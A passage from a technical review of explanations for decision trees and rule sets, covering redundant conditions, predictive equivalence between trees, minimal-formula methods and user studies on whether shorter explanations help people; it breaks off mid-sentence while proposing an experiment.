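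The conditions of Siala and colleagues exclude this case under only one reading of their definition. They write the default as a rule with an empty condition, but do not clearly state whether it counts when they compare the inputs that each class's rules cover. If it does not count, dropping x2 = 1 extends the coverage of class 1 to new inputs, so the literal is not redundant and the result wrongly makes {1, 2} an AXp. If the default does count, its empty condition covers every input, so every rule that predicts the default class is redundant. The result assumes that no rule is redundant, so it does not apply to this set.

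Their experiments suggest that the default did not count. Only 16 of the 127 decision sets they trained with Orange, a data mining toolbox, contained a redundant rule. Far more should have contained one if every rule for the default class had been redundant.

The result can be repaired in two ways. One is to require that the default never fires, which a solver can check in a single call by looking for an input that fails every rule. The other is to call a literal redundant if every input that its rule would newly cover without it already gets the rule's prediction, whether from another rule or from the default. By that definition x2 = 1 is redundant, and the result holds for every rule that fires. The result needs no repair for rules that predict a class other than the default, because the default cannot supply their prediction.

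Even the repaired result does not help when no rule fires. In the small set, this happens when x1 = 0 and x3 = 0. The reader then has to exclude the second rule, and x3 = 0 is enough to exclude it.

A person cannot always see whether a set meets these conditions. Conflicts between two short rules are easy to find, but whether a literal is globally redundant may depend on many other rules together, and checking this is a satisfiability problem. A program needs to check the conditions only once for each model. If the model passes, anyone can read explanations from its rules without further computation.

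### Making a set from a tree

*No silver bullet* reports no rigorous method that guarantees a decision set will both make a prediction for every input and have no negative overlap. The paths of a well-formed tree already form such a set, but their conditions are often redundant. In *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva remove this redundancy. They compute one AXp for each path, using only the features on that path, then turn each AXp into a rule and delete duplicates. The new set covers every input because each rule covers at least the inputs that follow its path. Rules for different classes cannot overlap because each rule guarantees the tree's prediction.

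Their example tree, which diagnoses a severe form of meningitis, has 13 paths and 75 conditions in total. The converted set has 12 rules and 44 conditions. One path tests age, petechiae (small spots on the skin), neck stiffness, vomiting and a zone, but its rule requires only an age over 5 and zone 0. Across trees for 44 datasets, the conversion reduced the average number of conditions from 566 to 423 and replaced an average of 74 paths with 66 rules.

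Without branches that lead to the right leaf, the reader may have to search through dozens of rules for one that applies. The conversion also works only if each rule is correct for every input it covers. Huang and Marques-Silva show that if a rule may be wrong for up to 10 per cent of those inputs, rules for different classes can overlap again.

### What common toolkits produce

Siala and colleagues trained 736 models on public datasets with four toolkits. Scikit-learn, a Python library, grows trees greedily, while Interpretable AI is designed to find optimal trees. Orange learns decision sets, and Boomer learns *boosted* rules, whose outputs the model combines. The researchers treated each path of a tree as a rule. The shares below are averages over the models that had at least one redundant literal of the given kind, with fractions dropped.

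| Toolkit | Models | Average rules | Models with local redundancy | Share of literals | Models with global redundancy | Share of literals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scikit-learn, classification | 196 | 35 | 123 | 7% | 175 | 33% |
| Scikit-learn, regression | 28 | 70 | 20 | 18% | 0 | – |
| Interpretable AI, classification | 177 | 17 | 82 | 3% | 135 | 10% |
| Interpretable AI, regression | 28 | 56 | 25 | 15% | 2 | 0% |
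| Orange | 127 | 175 | 1 | 0% | 13 | 0% |
| Boomer | 180 | 97 | 6 | 0% | 20 | 0% |

The averages leave out 57 models that exceeded the one-hour time limit. In a regression tree, a literal can be globally redundant only if at least two leaves predict exactly the same number, which is rare.

The constraints in this experiment related only different values of the same feature, such as "over 40" and "over 30". Local redundancy therefore comes from repeated tests of one feature, which a reader can easily merge. Global redundancy is more serious, and in classification trees it is another way of describing the redundant paths discussed earlier. Siala and colleagues take the lower figures for Interpretable AI as a sign that optimal trees tend to reduce redundancy. But those trees also had half as many leaves and were limited to a depth of seven, against nine for scikit-learn's classification trees,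 so size may explain part of the difference.

Orange's decision sets have the opposite problem to trees. Their rules contain almost no redundant literals, but about 50 per cent of the pairs of rules with different predictions overlap, meaning that both rules can apply to the same input. The average set has 175 rules and only 405 conditions, or about 2.3 per rule, and the conditions of such short rules are seldom incompatible. In a set of that size, a typical rule conflicts with dozens of others, so a reader cannot take its conditions as sufficient for its prediction without knowing how the model resolves conflicts.

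The 50 per cent figure counts pairs of rules, not people, and two rules may overlap only on inputs that are very rare, or impossible for reasons that the constraints did not include. Lakkaraju and colleagues' measure reflects how common a conflict is in the data, but it misses conflicts that the data do not contain. Their measure is better for estimating how often a reader will meet a conflict. Only a check of all possible inputs can show that a rule guarantees its prediction.

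In Boomer's models, 99 per cent of the pairs with different outputs overlap, as Siala and colleagues expected. Boosting adds rules one at a time, each to correct errors that the earlier ones leave. The model then adds up the scores of all the rules that fire, so it needs rules to overlap in order to work. The lender's original policy can take this form:

- IF past default THEN **−2**
- IF steady income THEN **+1**
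- IF guarantor THEN **+3**
- Approve if the total is above 0

Every pair of these rules can fire together with different scores, so negative overlap is 100 per cent. A reader can still tell that a guarantor is enough for approval, because the lowest total with one is 3 − 2 = 1. With about a hundred rules, many of which have several conditions, finding the lowest total is a hard search problem. No single rule is the reason for a prediction, since each only contributes to the total. Boomer's models had 49 different outputs on average, which suggests that the count includes pairs of scores that favour the same class. The 99 per cent figure is therefore not comparable with Orange's 50 per cent.

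Siala and colleagues found similar conflicts in rules that explain black boxes. They tested Anchors, a widely known method that explains a single prediction of any model with a rule that should hold for nearly all similar cases. They generated rules for four kinds of model on three datasets, about income, reoffending and loans. Between 0.25 and 9.38 per cent of the pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped, much lower rates than Orange's. But a person who satisfies both rules in an overlapping pair has two explanations that imply different predictions, and at least one is wrong about that person.

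## Different trees for the same function, and rewriting a tree as a formula

Rewriting a tree as a decision set changes the reasons a person reads from the model without changing any prediction. Testing the features in a different order can do the same. Suppose a scholarship goes to students who live in the district (x1 = 1) and have passed an exam (x2 = 1). Two trees compute this function, x1 AND x2. One tests residence first and then the exam for residents, while the other tests the exam first and then residence for students who passed.

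| Student | Path if residence comes first | Path if the exam comes first | AXps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | not resident | failed | {1} and {2} |
| (0, 1) | not resident | passed, not resident | {1} |
| (1, 0) | resident, failed | failed | {2} |
| (1, 1) | resident, passed | passed, resident | {1, 2} |

The two trees give different reasons for a student who lives elsewhere and failed the exam. Both reasons are correct and irreducible, but each tree shows only one. For students who meet only one requirement, one tree's path is exactly the AXp and the other's includes an unnecessary condition. Changing the order of the tests only changes which of these students get the unnecessary condition.

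*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls two trees *predictively equivalent* if they give the same prediction on every input. An algorithm that scores trees by accuracy and size has no basis for choosing between the two scholarship trees, so the reason given to a rejected student may depend on which tree training happened to produce.

The order of the tests also affects Gini importance, a common score for how much a feature matters to a tree. It adds up how far each test on the feature reduces the mixing of classes, measured as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of cases in class 1. Suppose half the students are residents and half passed the exam, independently of each other. A quarter get the scholarship, so the mixing starts at 0.375. Testing residence first reduces it to 0.25, and testing the exam next reduces it to 0, so residence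 scores 0.125 and the exam 0.25. If the exam comes first, the scores are reversed, although both trees make the same decisions.

### From a tree to a formula

McTavish and colleagues, who include Rudin, accept the finding of Izza and colleagues that paths contain superfluous conditions. They respond by removing the order of the tests. For each class, they compute a minimal DNF, which is an OR of as few ANDs as possible that covers exactly the inputs in that class. They use the Quine-McCluskey method, a technique from the 1950s for simplifying logical formulas. One way to carry it out by hand is as follows:

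1. Write each path to the class as a conjunction.
2. Find two conjunctions that contradict each other on exactly one feature, and join their remaining conditions into a new conjunction. It also guarantees the class, because any input that meets it also meets one of the original two.
3. Delete every conjunction that contains all the conditions of a shorter one. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new appears. The result is the complete list of prime implicants, also called the Blake canonical form.
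4. Keep the fewest conjunctions that together cover every input in the class.

The loan tree at the start of this report has three paths to approval:

- no past default AND steady income
- no past default AND no steady income AND guarantor
- past default AND guarantor

The two paths with a guarantor contradict each other only on the past default, so they combine into "no steady income AND guarantor". The path with a steady income and the path with a past default also contradict each other only on the past default, and they give "steady income AND guarantor". These two new conjunctions differ only on income, so they combine into "guarantor". That makes every longer conjunction with a guarantor unnecessary. The same steps shorten one of the two refusal paths, and the result is:

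- IF guarantor THEN **approve**
- IF no past default AND steady income THEN **approve**
- IF no steady income AND no guarantor THEN **refuse**
- IF past default AND no guarantor THEN **refuse**

The applicant whose only asset is a guarantor now gets a reason with one condition instead of three. Every applicant satisfies at least one rule, rules for different outcomes never overlap, and no rule has an unnecessary condition. Any rule that applies is therefore an AXp, and nobody has to run a program for each new applicant. Huang and Marques-Silva converted trees into decision sets for a similar reason, since running an explanation program may be impractical where time or power is scarce. Their method produces the same four rules for this tree, but it may keep more rules than necessary on other trees because it does not search for the smallest collection.

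### A valid reason that the shortest formula omits

Another lender requires a guarantor from applicants under 25 and a steady income from everyone else:

- Under 25?
  - Yes: guarantor?
    - Yes: **approve**
    - No: **refuse**
  - No: steady income?
    - Yes: **approve**
    - No: **refuse**

The two paths to approval are "under 25 AND guarantor" and "25 or over AND steady income". They contradict each other only on age, so step 2 adds "guarantor AND steady income". This is a third valid reason, because the lender approves anyone with both, whatever their age. Step 4 removes it because everyone it covers already satisfies one of the other two, depending on their age.

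A 24-year-old with a guarantor and a steady income therefore reads that the lender approved her because she is under 25 and has a guarantor. This explanation is correct and irreducible, but the omitted reason would be more useful to her because it will still hold when she turns 25.

The omission also matters when information is missing. If an applicant has a guarantor and a steady income but does not give an age, neither remaining conjunction is known to hold, although the lender would approve the applicant at any age. McTavish and colleagues solve this by putting the known values into the formula and simplifying it again, or by using the complete list from step 3. They tested the approach on small trees for four datasets, removing each yes-or-no feature with 50 per cent probability. The formula determined the prediction in 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the path did. In the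 additional cases, a person following the tree would have stopped at a missing value that could not have affected the prediction.

### How many near-optimal trees are duplicates

Equivalent trees are common among models that fit the data about equally well. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models that score within a fixed margin of the best. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, see it as a way for users to apply knowledge and preferences that are hard to build into a training objective. A user may have thousands of trees to compare, but choosing between two equivalent ones doesn't change any predictions.

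McTavish and colleagues counted the duplicates among trees at most three tests deep. They scored each tree by its error rate plus 0.01 per leaf and kept every tree within 0.02 of the best score. For the COMPAS data, which record whether police arrested each of 6,907 people within two years of release, this gave an average of 12,785 trees. A simple existing filter, which removes trees in which a final test leads to the same prediction on both sides, left 3,913. Comparing the formulas of those trees removed almost half of them, leaving 2,135.

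Even 2,135 was too high, because the method treated "age at most 30" and "age at most 40" as unrelated features. A tree that tests both before predicting an arrest gets the formula "at most 40 AND at most 30", while an equivalent tree that tests only the lower limit gets "at most 30". The longer formula also contains a superfluous condition, so the guarantee of irreducible reasons does not fully extend to numeric features. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, link the thresholds and find more duplicates:

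| Dataset | All near-optimal trees | Without pointless final tests | Different formulas | Different functions, with thresholds linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 | 641 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 | 436 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 | 4,267 |
| Credit | 8,086 | 1,969 | 1,154 | 752 |

For COMPAS, 95 per cent of the trees are duplicates. The remaining 641 still give different predictions for some inputs, so the Rashomon effect remains. Some may differ only on inputs that cannot occur. For example, the breast cancer data include the area, radius and perimeter of cell nuclei, and two trees may differ only for a nucleus with a large area and an impossibly small perimeter.

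### The reply from Marques-Silva and Ignatiev

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, agree that removing duplicates is important but object to using minimal formulas to do this.

Their main objection is that the Quine-McCluskey method can need exponential time and memory, because it lists all the prime implicants before choosing among them. The number of AXps can grow exponentially with the size of a tree, as in the earlier example with 256 of them. They construct trees with 6r + 3 nodes in which one class has at least 2^r prime implicants.

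The delays began with small trees. SymPy, the software library McTavish and colleagues had used, took 0.13 seconds for a tree with 21 nodes and 46 minutes for one with 39. It had not finished with a 45-node tree after nearly 42 hours.

A separate objection is that a function can have several minimal formulas. Suppose the prediction is 1 unless three yes-or-no features all have the same value. Two formulas describe this equally briefly:

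(x1 = 1 AND x2 = 0) OR (x2 = 1 AND x3 = 0) OR (x3 = 1 AND x1 = 0)

(x1 = 0 AND x2 = 1) OR (x2 = 0 AND x3 = 1) OR (x3 = 0 AND x1 = 1)

The two formulas have no conjunction in common. For the input (1, 0, 0), the upper formula gives features 1 and 2 as the reason, while the lower one gives features 1 and 3. If a program converted two equivalent trees into these two formulas, comparing the formulas would wrongly suggest that the trees compute different functions. Siala and colleagues note a similar effect in decision sets, where removing redundant rules in a different order can leave a different set.

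McTavish and colleagues had ruled this out in their proof by sorting the prime implicants and requiring the program to choose among them deterministically, so that the same input always produces the same choice. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept the proof under those conditions, but doubt that ordinary software formally guarantees deterministic choices. They report no failures, and McTavish and colleagues told them that the code had been inspected and tested. A failure could only make the program miss duplicates, so it could not have exaggerated the reduction from 12,785 trees to 2,135. Comparing complete lists of prime implicants would avoid the problem, because each function has only one such list, but that list may be exponentially long.

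A program can test whether two trees are equivalent using only the original trees. It compares each path in one tree with every path in the other that leads to a different class. If some input can follow both paths, the trees disagree on that input. If no such pair exists, the trees are equivalent.

In the scholarship example, the residence-first tree accepts students on the path (x1 = 1, x2 = 1). The exam-first tree rejects students on two paths, (x2 = 0) and (x2 = 1, x1 = 0). Both contradict the accepting path, so no student can be accepted by the first tree and rejected by the second. The same holds with the trees exchanged, so four comparisons prove that the trees are equivalent. The time this check takes grows polynomially with the size of the trees. One such check took 3.7 seconds for a tree with 1,203 nodes and at least 2^200 prime implicants.

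A similar comparison shows whether the known values of an incomplete record already determine its prediction. A single path can still be shortened in polynomial time. We can use these methods to answer particular questions about a tree, but they do not produce a short description of the whole model. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev concede that selecting the fewest conjunctions may matter for interpretability, though it is not needed to test equivalence.

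### How much the cost matters for small trees

Exponential growth is not a practical obstacle for the trees in the COMPAS count. A tree at most three tests deep has at most seven tests, so its formula involves at most seven yes-or-no features, which have at most 128 combinations of values. A person could find the minimal formula slowly by hand, and a program can find it easily.

The limit is not far above that size, however. When McTavish and colleagues repeated their experiment on missing values with trees of depth four and five, the COMPAS and wine runs did not finish within 12 hours. They then skipped the simplification wherever it involved more than eight variables. These trees were trained on real data, so the difficulty also arises outside examples built to cause it. The paper also includes a faster method for missing values, which follows every branch the known values allow and checks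 whether all the leaves it reaches give the same prediction.

Part of the delay in the reply's experiment comes from the software. On the 45-node tree where SymPy could not finish, a prototype by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev listed all the prime implicants in under three minutes, though it did not then select the fewest needed. One class had 382 prime implicants. The tree has only 23 leaves and would fit on a page, so the complete list of reasons is much harder to read here than the tree.

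The 2026 paper largely settles the computational dispute. McTavish and colleagues now describe the Quine-McCluskey approach as suitable only for shallow trees and no longer use it to find duplicates. They credit J. R. B. Cockett with an efficient way to compute equivalence in 1987 and Hans Zantema with a polynomial-time test in 1998. But comparing every pair would also be slow, since 12,785 trees form about 82 million pairs. Their program instead keeps a list of inputs chosen so that any two different functions found so far give different predictions on at least one of them. A new tree can match at most one kept tree on all these inputs, so it needs at most one full comparison. If the two trees differ, the comparison yields an input on which their predictions differ, and the program adds it to the list. This method was several orders of magnitude faster than both earlier approaches.

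They also search for the smallest tree equivalent to a given one, which is NP-hard but manageable for small trees. The loan tree, for instance, has five leaves, but testing the guarantor first reduces it to four. The path for the applicant with only a guarantor then has a single condition.

### Whether interpretability belongs to the form or the function

The smaller loan tree makes the same predictions as the original, but it is easier to read. Whether it is more *interpretable* depends on whether that word describes a model's written form or the function the model computes.

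If interpretability is a property of the function a model computes, equivalent models are equally interpretable. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that two classifiers are equivalent exactly when they have the same AXps for every class, so any definition based only on the length of AXps has this consequence. A developer could not improve a model's interpretability score by rearranging it, and the possible reasons for a student's rejection would not depend on which of the equivalent trees training produced. However, a forest of a hundred trees that computes x1 AND x2 would then be as interpretable as a tree with three leaves. The claim that all decision trees are interpretable would also become untenable. A tree can express any function of yes-or-no features, so every such function would have to be interpretable, including those computed by neural networks.

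If interpretability is a property of a model's form, the tree can be more interpretable than the forest, and rewriting a model can make it more interpretable without reducing its accuracy. But anyone who claims that a model is interpretable must then say which version people will read. This view also doesn't justify treating a path as *the* reason for a prediction, because an equivalent tree may give a different reason.

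Neither answer covers everything that people want from an interpretable model. The function determines which facts were enough for a prediction, but how easily a person can find those facts, and in what order they need to collect them, depends on the form. McTavish and colleagues make a similar distinction when they list what changes between equivalent trees. The predictions stay the same, but the expected cost of reaching them may differ, which matters if one feature requires an expensive medical test. A tree may also test a feature that can never affect the outcome, and the smallest equivalent tree leaves that test out.

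McTavish and colleagues suggest showing people a small tree but collecting the feature values in a different order. They gave each feature a random cost from 1 to 10 and trained a program to choose which feature to obtain next, stopping once the known values determined the prediction. On all four main datasets, this had a lower average cost than following the tree and changed no predictions. However, the displayed tree no longer shows how the decision was reached, which is one of the main things Rudin values in an interpretable model.

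Treating interpretability as a property of the function also requires deciding which inputs are possible. Suppose everyone in a lender's records from one postcode belongs to the same ethnic group, and no one from elsewhere does. A program that learned this pattern could replace a test of postcode with a test of ethnicity and treat the two trees as equivalent. McTavish and colleagues warn of this risk for future methods that infer such dependencies from data. The new tree would make the same predictions for everyone in the records, but it would openly use a protected characteristic, and it could make a different prediction for a new applicant from that postcode.

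## Whether people understand shorter explanations better

The case against path explanations assumes that people find a reason with fewer conditions easier to grasp. Izza and colleagues call this generally accepted and point to the cognitive limits of human decision makers. One can prove that dropping a superfluous condition makes an explanation cover more cases, but only experiments can show whether people understand the shorter version better. The answer may depend on whether the experiments measure how fast people read an explanation, how accurately they use it, how much they like it or how readily they believe it.

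### What Miller's seven items show

The usual evidence for a limit on how long an explanation can be is a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, summarise it as claiming that people can hold about seven items in working memory at once. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* cites the same paper to argue that even an AXp may be too long for people to understand.

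Miller's limit applies to what people can keep in mind, whereas an applicant with a printed list of ten conditions can check them one at a time. A single item can also combine several pieces of information. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember as nine items but easy as three, CIA, FBI and NSA, and a reader can likewise combine "over 30" and "under 40" into "in their thirties". A limit of seven items is therefore not a limit of seven conditions. Even if it were, it would not favour an AXp with five features over a path with six, since both are within the limit, although the paths with 40 or more tests that Izza and colleagues found in large trees would exceed it.

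Short descriptions can also be hard to use. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, repeat a joke about driving directions that tell people to take every left turn except those onto prime-numbered highways or streets named after presidents. The directions may be the shortest possible, but nobody would want to follow them.

### Early comparisons of tables, trees and rules

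In 2000 the computer scientist Michael Pazzani complained that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to understand. Johan Huysmans and colleagues were among the first to test this, in a 2011 comparison of decision tables, trees and rules. Participants answered questions about credit scoring models less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence when the models were larger, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. They preferred decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid, and answered more accurately with them. Fürnkranz and colleagues object that Huysmans's team did not report how much the participants knew about the subject, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the result.

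In 2016, Rok Piltaver and colleagues timed people as they used decision trees of different shapes to classify cases, explain predictions, check statements and discover patterns. They found that a tree's complexity was clearly related to how well people could use it.

Opinions did not always match performance. In 2011 Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson asked 100 students which of two models was more understandable, and the students sometimes chose the larger one. In *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Bibal and Frénay (2016) noted that research had split into two traditions with almost no contact. Some researchers counted nodes or rules without checking whether the counts matched readers' judgments, while others surveyed readers without looking for counts that would predict their answers.

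In the same year, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec found that students described the conditions for a class faster and more accurately from a decision set than from a decision list. This fits the earlier finding that a rule in a list depends on the rules above it. But their experiment compared two forms of model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer conditions.

### Which kinds of length cost time

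Lage and colleagues varied one kind of complexity at a time. They wrote decision sets by hand about the food preferences or medical treatment of fictional aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check whether a given one was right, or say whether its correctness would change if an observation changed. The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take very long breaks.

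The table gives the estimated extra time per question, counting correct answers only.

| Change | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line in the decision set | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each line's output | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more newly defined concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |
| A "what if" question instead of a prediction, in the experiment on length | 21.0 s | 13.7 s |

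Going from two lines to ten therefore added only eight or nine seconds to a reader's time, while each new concept added as much time as five or six lines. The figures for repetition were not statistically significant. Lage and colleagues write that the effect of length was significant only for recipes, but in their table it is significant only for medicines.

Readers were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when the set defined a concept separately and then referred to it by name than when it wrote the concept out within a longer line. The simpler lines may have taken more time because readers had to search for the definition.

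None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Length could still make explanations harder to understand, because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded people who failed the practice questions. The remaining participants may have stayed accurate by spending longer on the harder sets. People did make more mistakes on "what if" questions than on predictions.

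The experiment did not vary the number of conditions in a single reason, so its figures do not apply directly to paths and AXps. If each condition added about as much time as each line, removing one or two from a shallow path would save a second or two, while cutting a path of 40 tests to an AXp with five features would save more than half a minute.

A survey about mathematical formulas also suggests that the kind of complexity matters more than the amount. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) collected 334 responses of eight questions each, such as which of four numbers was closest to a formula's output. They combined correctness and confidence into a score and estimated how it fell as formulas grew. They estimated that adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, while taking a sine lowers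 it by 4.1, and applying another such function directly to the result lowers it by a further 8.6. A simple count of parts would have missed most of these differences. However, the estimate explains only about half of the variation in the scores, and the survey tested formulas rather than rules.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

A person who can predict what a model will do may still fail to notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested both abilities in experiments with 3,800 participants, using models that predict house prices. The models behaved identically but differed in whether they used few or many features and whether participants could see how they worked.

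People who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but they were no better at following it when doing so would have helped them. Seeing the model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting for the model's sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

This result is evidence against the assumption that people who can see how a model works will supervise it better, but not against short explanations. If too much information was the problem, an AXp might help by showing less than a path. But a path might reveal that the model tests a feature it should ignore, and an AXp can omit that feature. The experiments did not compare AXps with paths, so they do not show which effect would be larger.

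### Understanding a rule and believing it

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish two properties that people tend to conflate when they call a model "interpretable". One model is more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more *plausible* if they are more likely to accept it. People could easily apply a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones, but they wouldn't believe it.

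Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that longer rules might be more plausible. A trunk is enough to identify an elephant, but "heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk" gives a fuller picture of one. They give a more realistic example from mushroom data, where two learned rules each cover only poisonous mushrooms. The shorter rule classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, and covers 2,160 mushrooms. The longer one requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and covers 2,192. They find the longer kind of rule more convincing, although the shorter one is easier to apply.

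To test this, they showed people pairs of rules about traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, films and mushrooms. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered a similar number of cases. In this and related experiments, 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments about which rule in a pair was more plausible. The results gave no evidence that people prefer shorter rules, and for two of the four topics people weakly preferred the longer ones.

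The researchers had chosen subjects that participants could follow but not check, and told them that they need not verify the rules, so the experiment measured which rule sounded right. But in earlier work that Fürnkranz and colleagues cite, medical experts also found rules more plausible when researchers added patient characteristics that the rules did not need. Bibal and Frénay mention that doctors may reject a simple tree because they doubt that it can represent a complex medical situation.

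This is a problem for both sides of the dispute about paths. Removing superfluous conditions may make an explanation less persuasive, but people may also find a path persuasive because of conditions that made no difference. "She has a clean record and a guarantor" may sound like a better reason for a loan than "she has a guarantor", even when the lender would have approved her with a past default. Plausibility can help people accept a correct explanation, but it isn't evidence that they understand it.

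Preferences can also differ from performance. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study in which 231 people used a tree, a program or text to predict what a computer-controlled agent would do. They preferred text to trees and programs, even though it did not necessarily help them predict the agent's actions accurately. People with little experience of computer science did predict better with one version of the text than with the tree, so their preference matched their performance.

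A study of financial models from August 2026 shows that preferences vary with profession. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, began with an equation that multiplies together powers of the features. They reduced it to its most important features and then rewrote the result in three simpler forms:

- a rule in words, such as "predict default when total payment is low and time since last payment is high"
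- a scorecard, which gives points for each condition
- a tally, which counts how many conditions hold

They showed 36 people all four versions of two models, one for loan defaults and one for fraud. With every version, 92 to 100 per cent of answers correctly identified how a condition affected the prediction. People rated all three simpler forms as easier than the equation. The 14 respondents from finance and risk chose the rule in words in 57 per cent of their assessments and the scorecard or tally in 29 per cent, but the 20 AI researchers chose the rule in words in 18 per cent and the scorecard or tally in 72 per cent.

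All four versions of a model used the same features, so these preferences are about layout, not the number of conditions. The simplifications also changed the model's predictions. On the loan data, a score for how well the model identifies defaults fell from 0.885 for the reduced equation to 0.642 for the rule in words and 0.329 for the scorecard. An AXp leaves the predictions unchanged because it doesn't alter the model.

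### Following a tree and remembering it

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) give the most detailed recent evidence on how people use trees. They trained neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms, and explained each network with either a small decision tree or a list of weights. To use the weights, a reader multiplies each feature by a number and adds up the results. In the main study, 340 participants predicted the network's answer in 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. Some participants saw a mixture of trees and weights.

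People who learned from trees did much better when they could see the tree. They got 78.7 per cent of the mushrooms right with the tree in view and 63.9 per cent from memory. For wine, the figures were 74.8 and 63.9 per cent. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. Following the tree perfectly would have given about 90 per cent, because the researchers chose cases in which the tree and the network agreed nine times out of ten.

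People who learned from weights did about equally well whether they could see the weights or had to remember them. Neither weights nor trees were better for every dataset. On the wine dataset, people working from memory scored 72.3 per cent if they had learned from weights and 63.9 per cent if they had learned from a tree. On the mushroom dataset, where the effects of the features do not simply add up, people who could see the tree scored 78.7 per cent, against 65.6 per cent for those who could see the weights.

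Interviews with 24 students suggest why trees are hard to remember. To follow a tree from memory, a person must recall the first feature, its threshold and the correct branch, and then do the same at the next test. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. Bin Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of such a reader, with imperfect memory and a tendency to save time. The model's average accuracy at predicting the network's answers was typically within about two percentage points of people's.

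Miller's limit is more relevant when people have to remember an explanation than when they can read it. A doctor who has to remember a rule on a ward round may benefit from a shorter one, even if a doctor with the rule on a screen does not. But the experiment does not directly support this. It found no significant difference between participants who saw trees two tests deep and those who saw trees three tests deep. Removing redundancy from a shallow tree usually saves only one or two conditions, so any benefit may be equally hard to detect.

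Participants also tried to alter the network's answer by changing one feature. For wine, people who had learned from trees succeeded 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 43.6 per cent for those who had learned from weights. The researchers judged each change by the network's answer, so people could fail even if they had read the tree correctly and chosen a change that would have worked on it.

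People may want to see only part of the tree. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for ordinary users, one participant wanted the tree to show only where their own house fell, so that they could follow the house's features. A path explanation does this. It is longer than an AXp but much shorter than the whole tree.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, tested whether people could follow a tree that imitates a program playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They gave 50 people the tree and four game situations, asked which action the tree would choose, and recorded response times and trust. They conclude that their method preserves human comprehensibility, but they had no comparison group, so the test can't show whether a shorter explanation would have worked better. The tree's features were numbers from a neural network that meant nothing to a player, so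 a person could trace the tree correctly without learning anything about the game. The published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree first tests feature 13.

### Removing conditions that do not matter

Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, come closest to comparing a path with an AXp. Their participants learned to classify fictional flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each subject, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations. One group's explanations included every condition that the program had used. A second group's left out the irrelevant conditions, and a third group's combined similar values, for example "water or mud" instead of "water". A fourth group saw explanations with both changes.

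Grouping values made people significantly more accurate, whether or not conditions were also removed, but removing conditions alone did not. People who saw both changes answered faster than those who saw full explanations or only grouped values. Removal was the only difference between seeing both changes and seeing only grouped values, so it probably saved time. But people who saw removal alone were not significantly faster than those who saw full explanations, so the abstract's claim that removal reduces effort holds only when values are also grouped. Neither change significantly affected people's confidence.

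The groups were small and uneven, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from removing conditions. Only 15 people saw explanations with conditions removed but values ungrouped, while 44 saw explanations with conditions removed and values grouped. The reported group sizes add up to 97, although the paper gives a total of 99.

The removed conditions were also not superfluous by the standard of an AXp. Saribatur and colleagues call a detail irrelevant if it makes no difference among a given set of cases. In their example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. They drop the spiky leaves because every flower in the set has them. An AXp that had to cover all conceivable flowers would keep that condition, because a flower without spiky leaves would get a different answer.

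Grouping values, as in "water or mud", resembles Marques-Silva's inflated explanations, which allow a range of values. If the benefit of grouping holds more generally, telling readers how far a value can vary may help them more than dropping a condition.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared how well people understand the same prediction from a full path and from an AXp. The tic-tac-toe tree from an earlier section could be used in such an experiment. When X holds only the bottom right and top right squares, the path has five conditions and the AXp has two. The squares would need to be presented as something neutral, such as lights on a panel, because people already know that holding the centre cannot hurt X.

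Researchers would assign people at random to read the path, the AXp, or the path with its two necessary conditions highlighted. They would tell everyone that the stated conditions guarantee the prediction, and then ask about new cases, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer:

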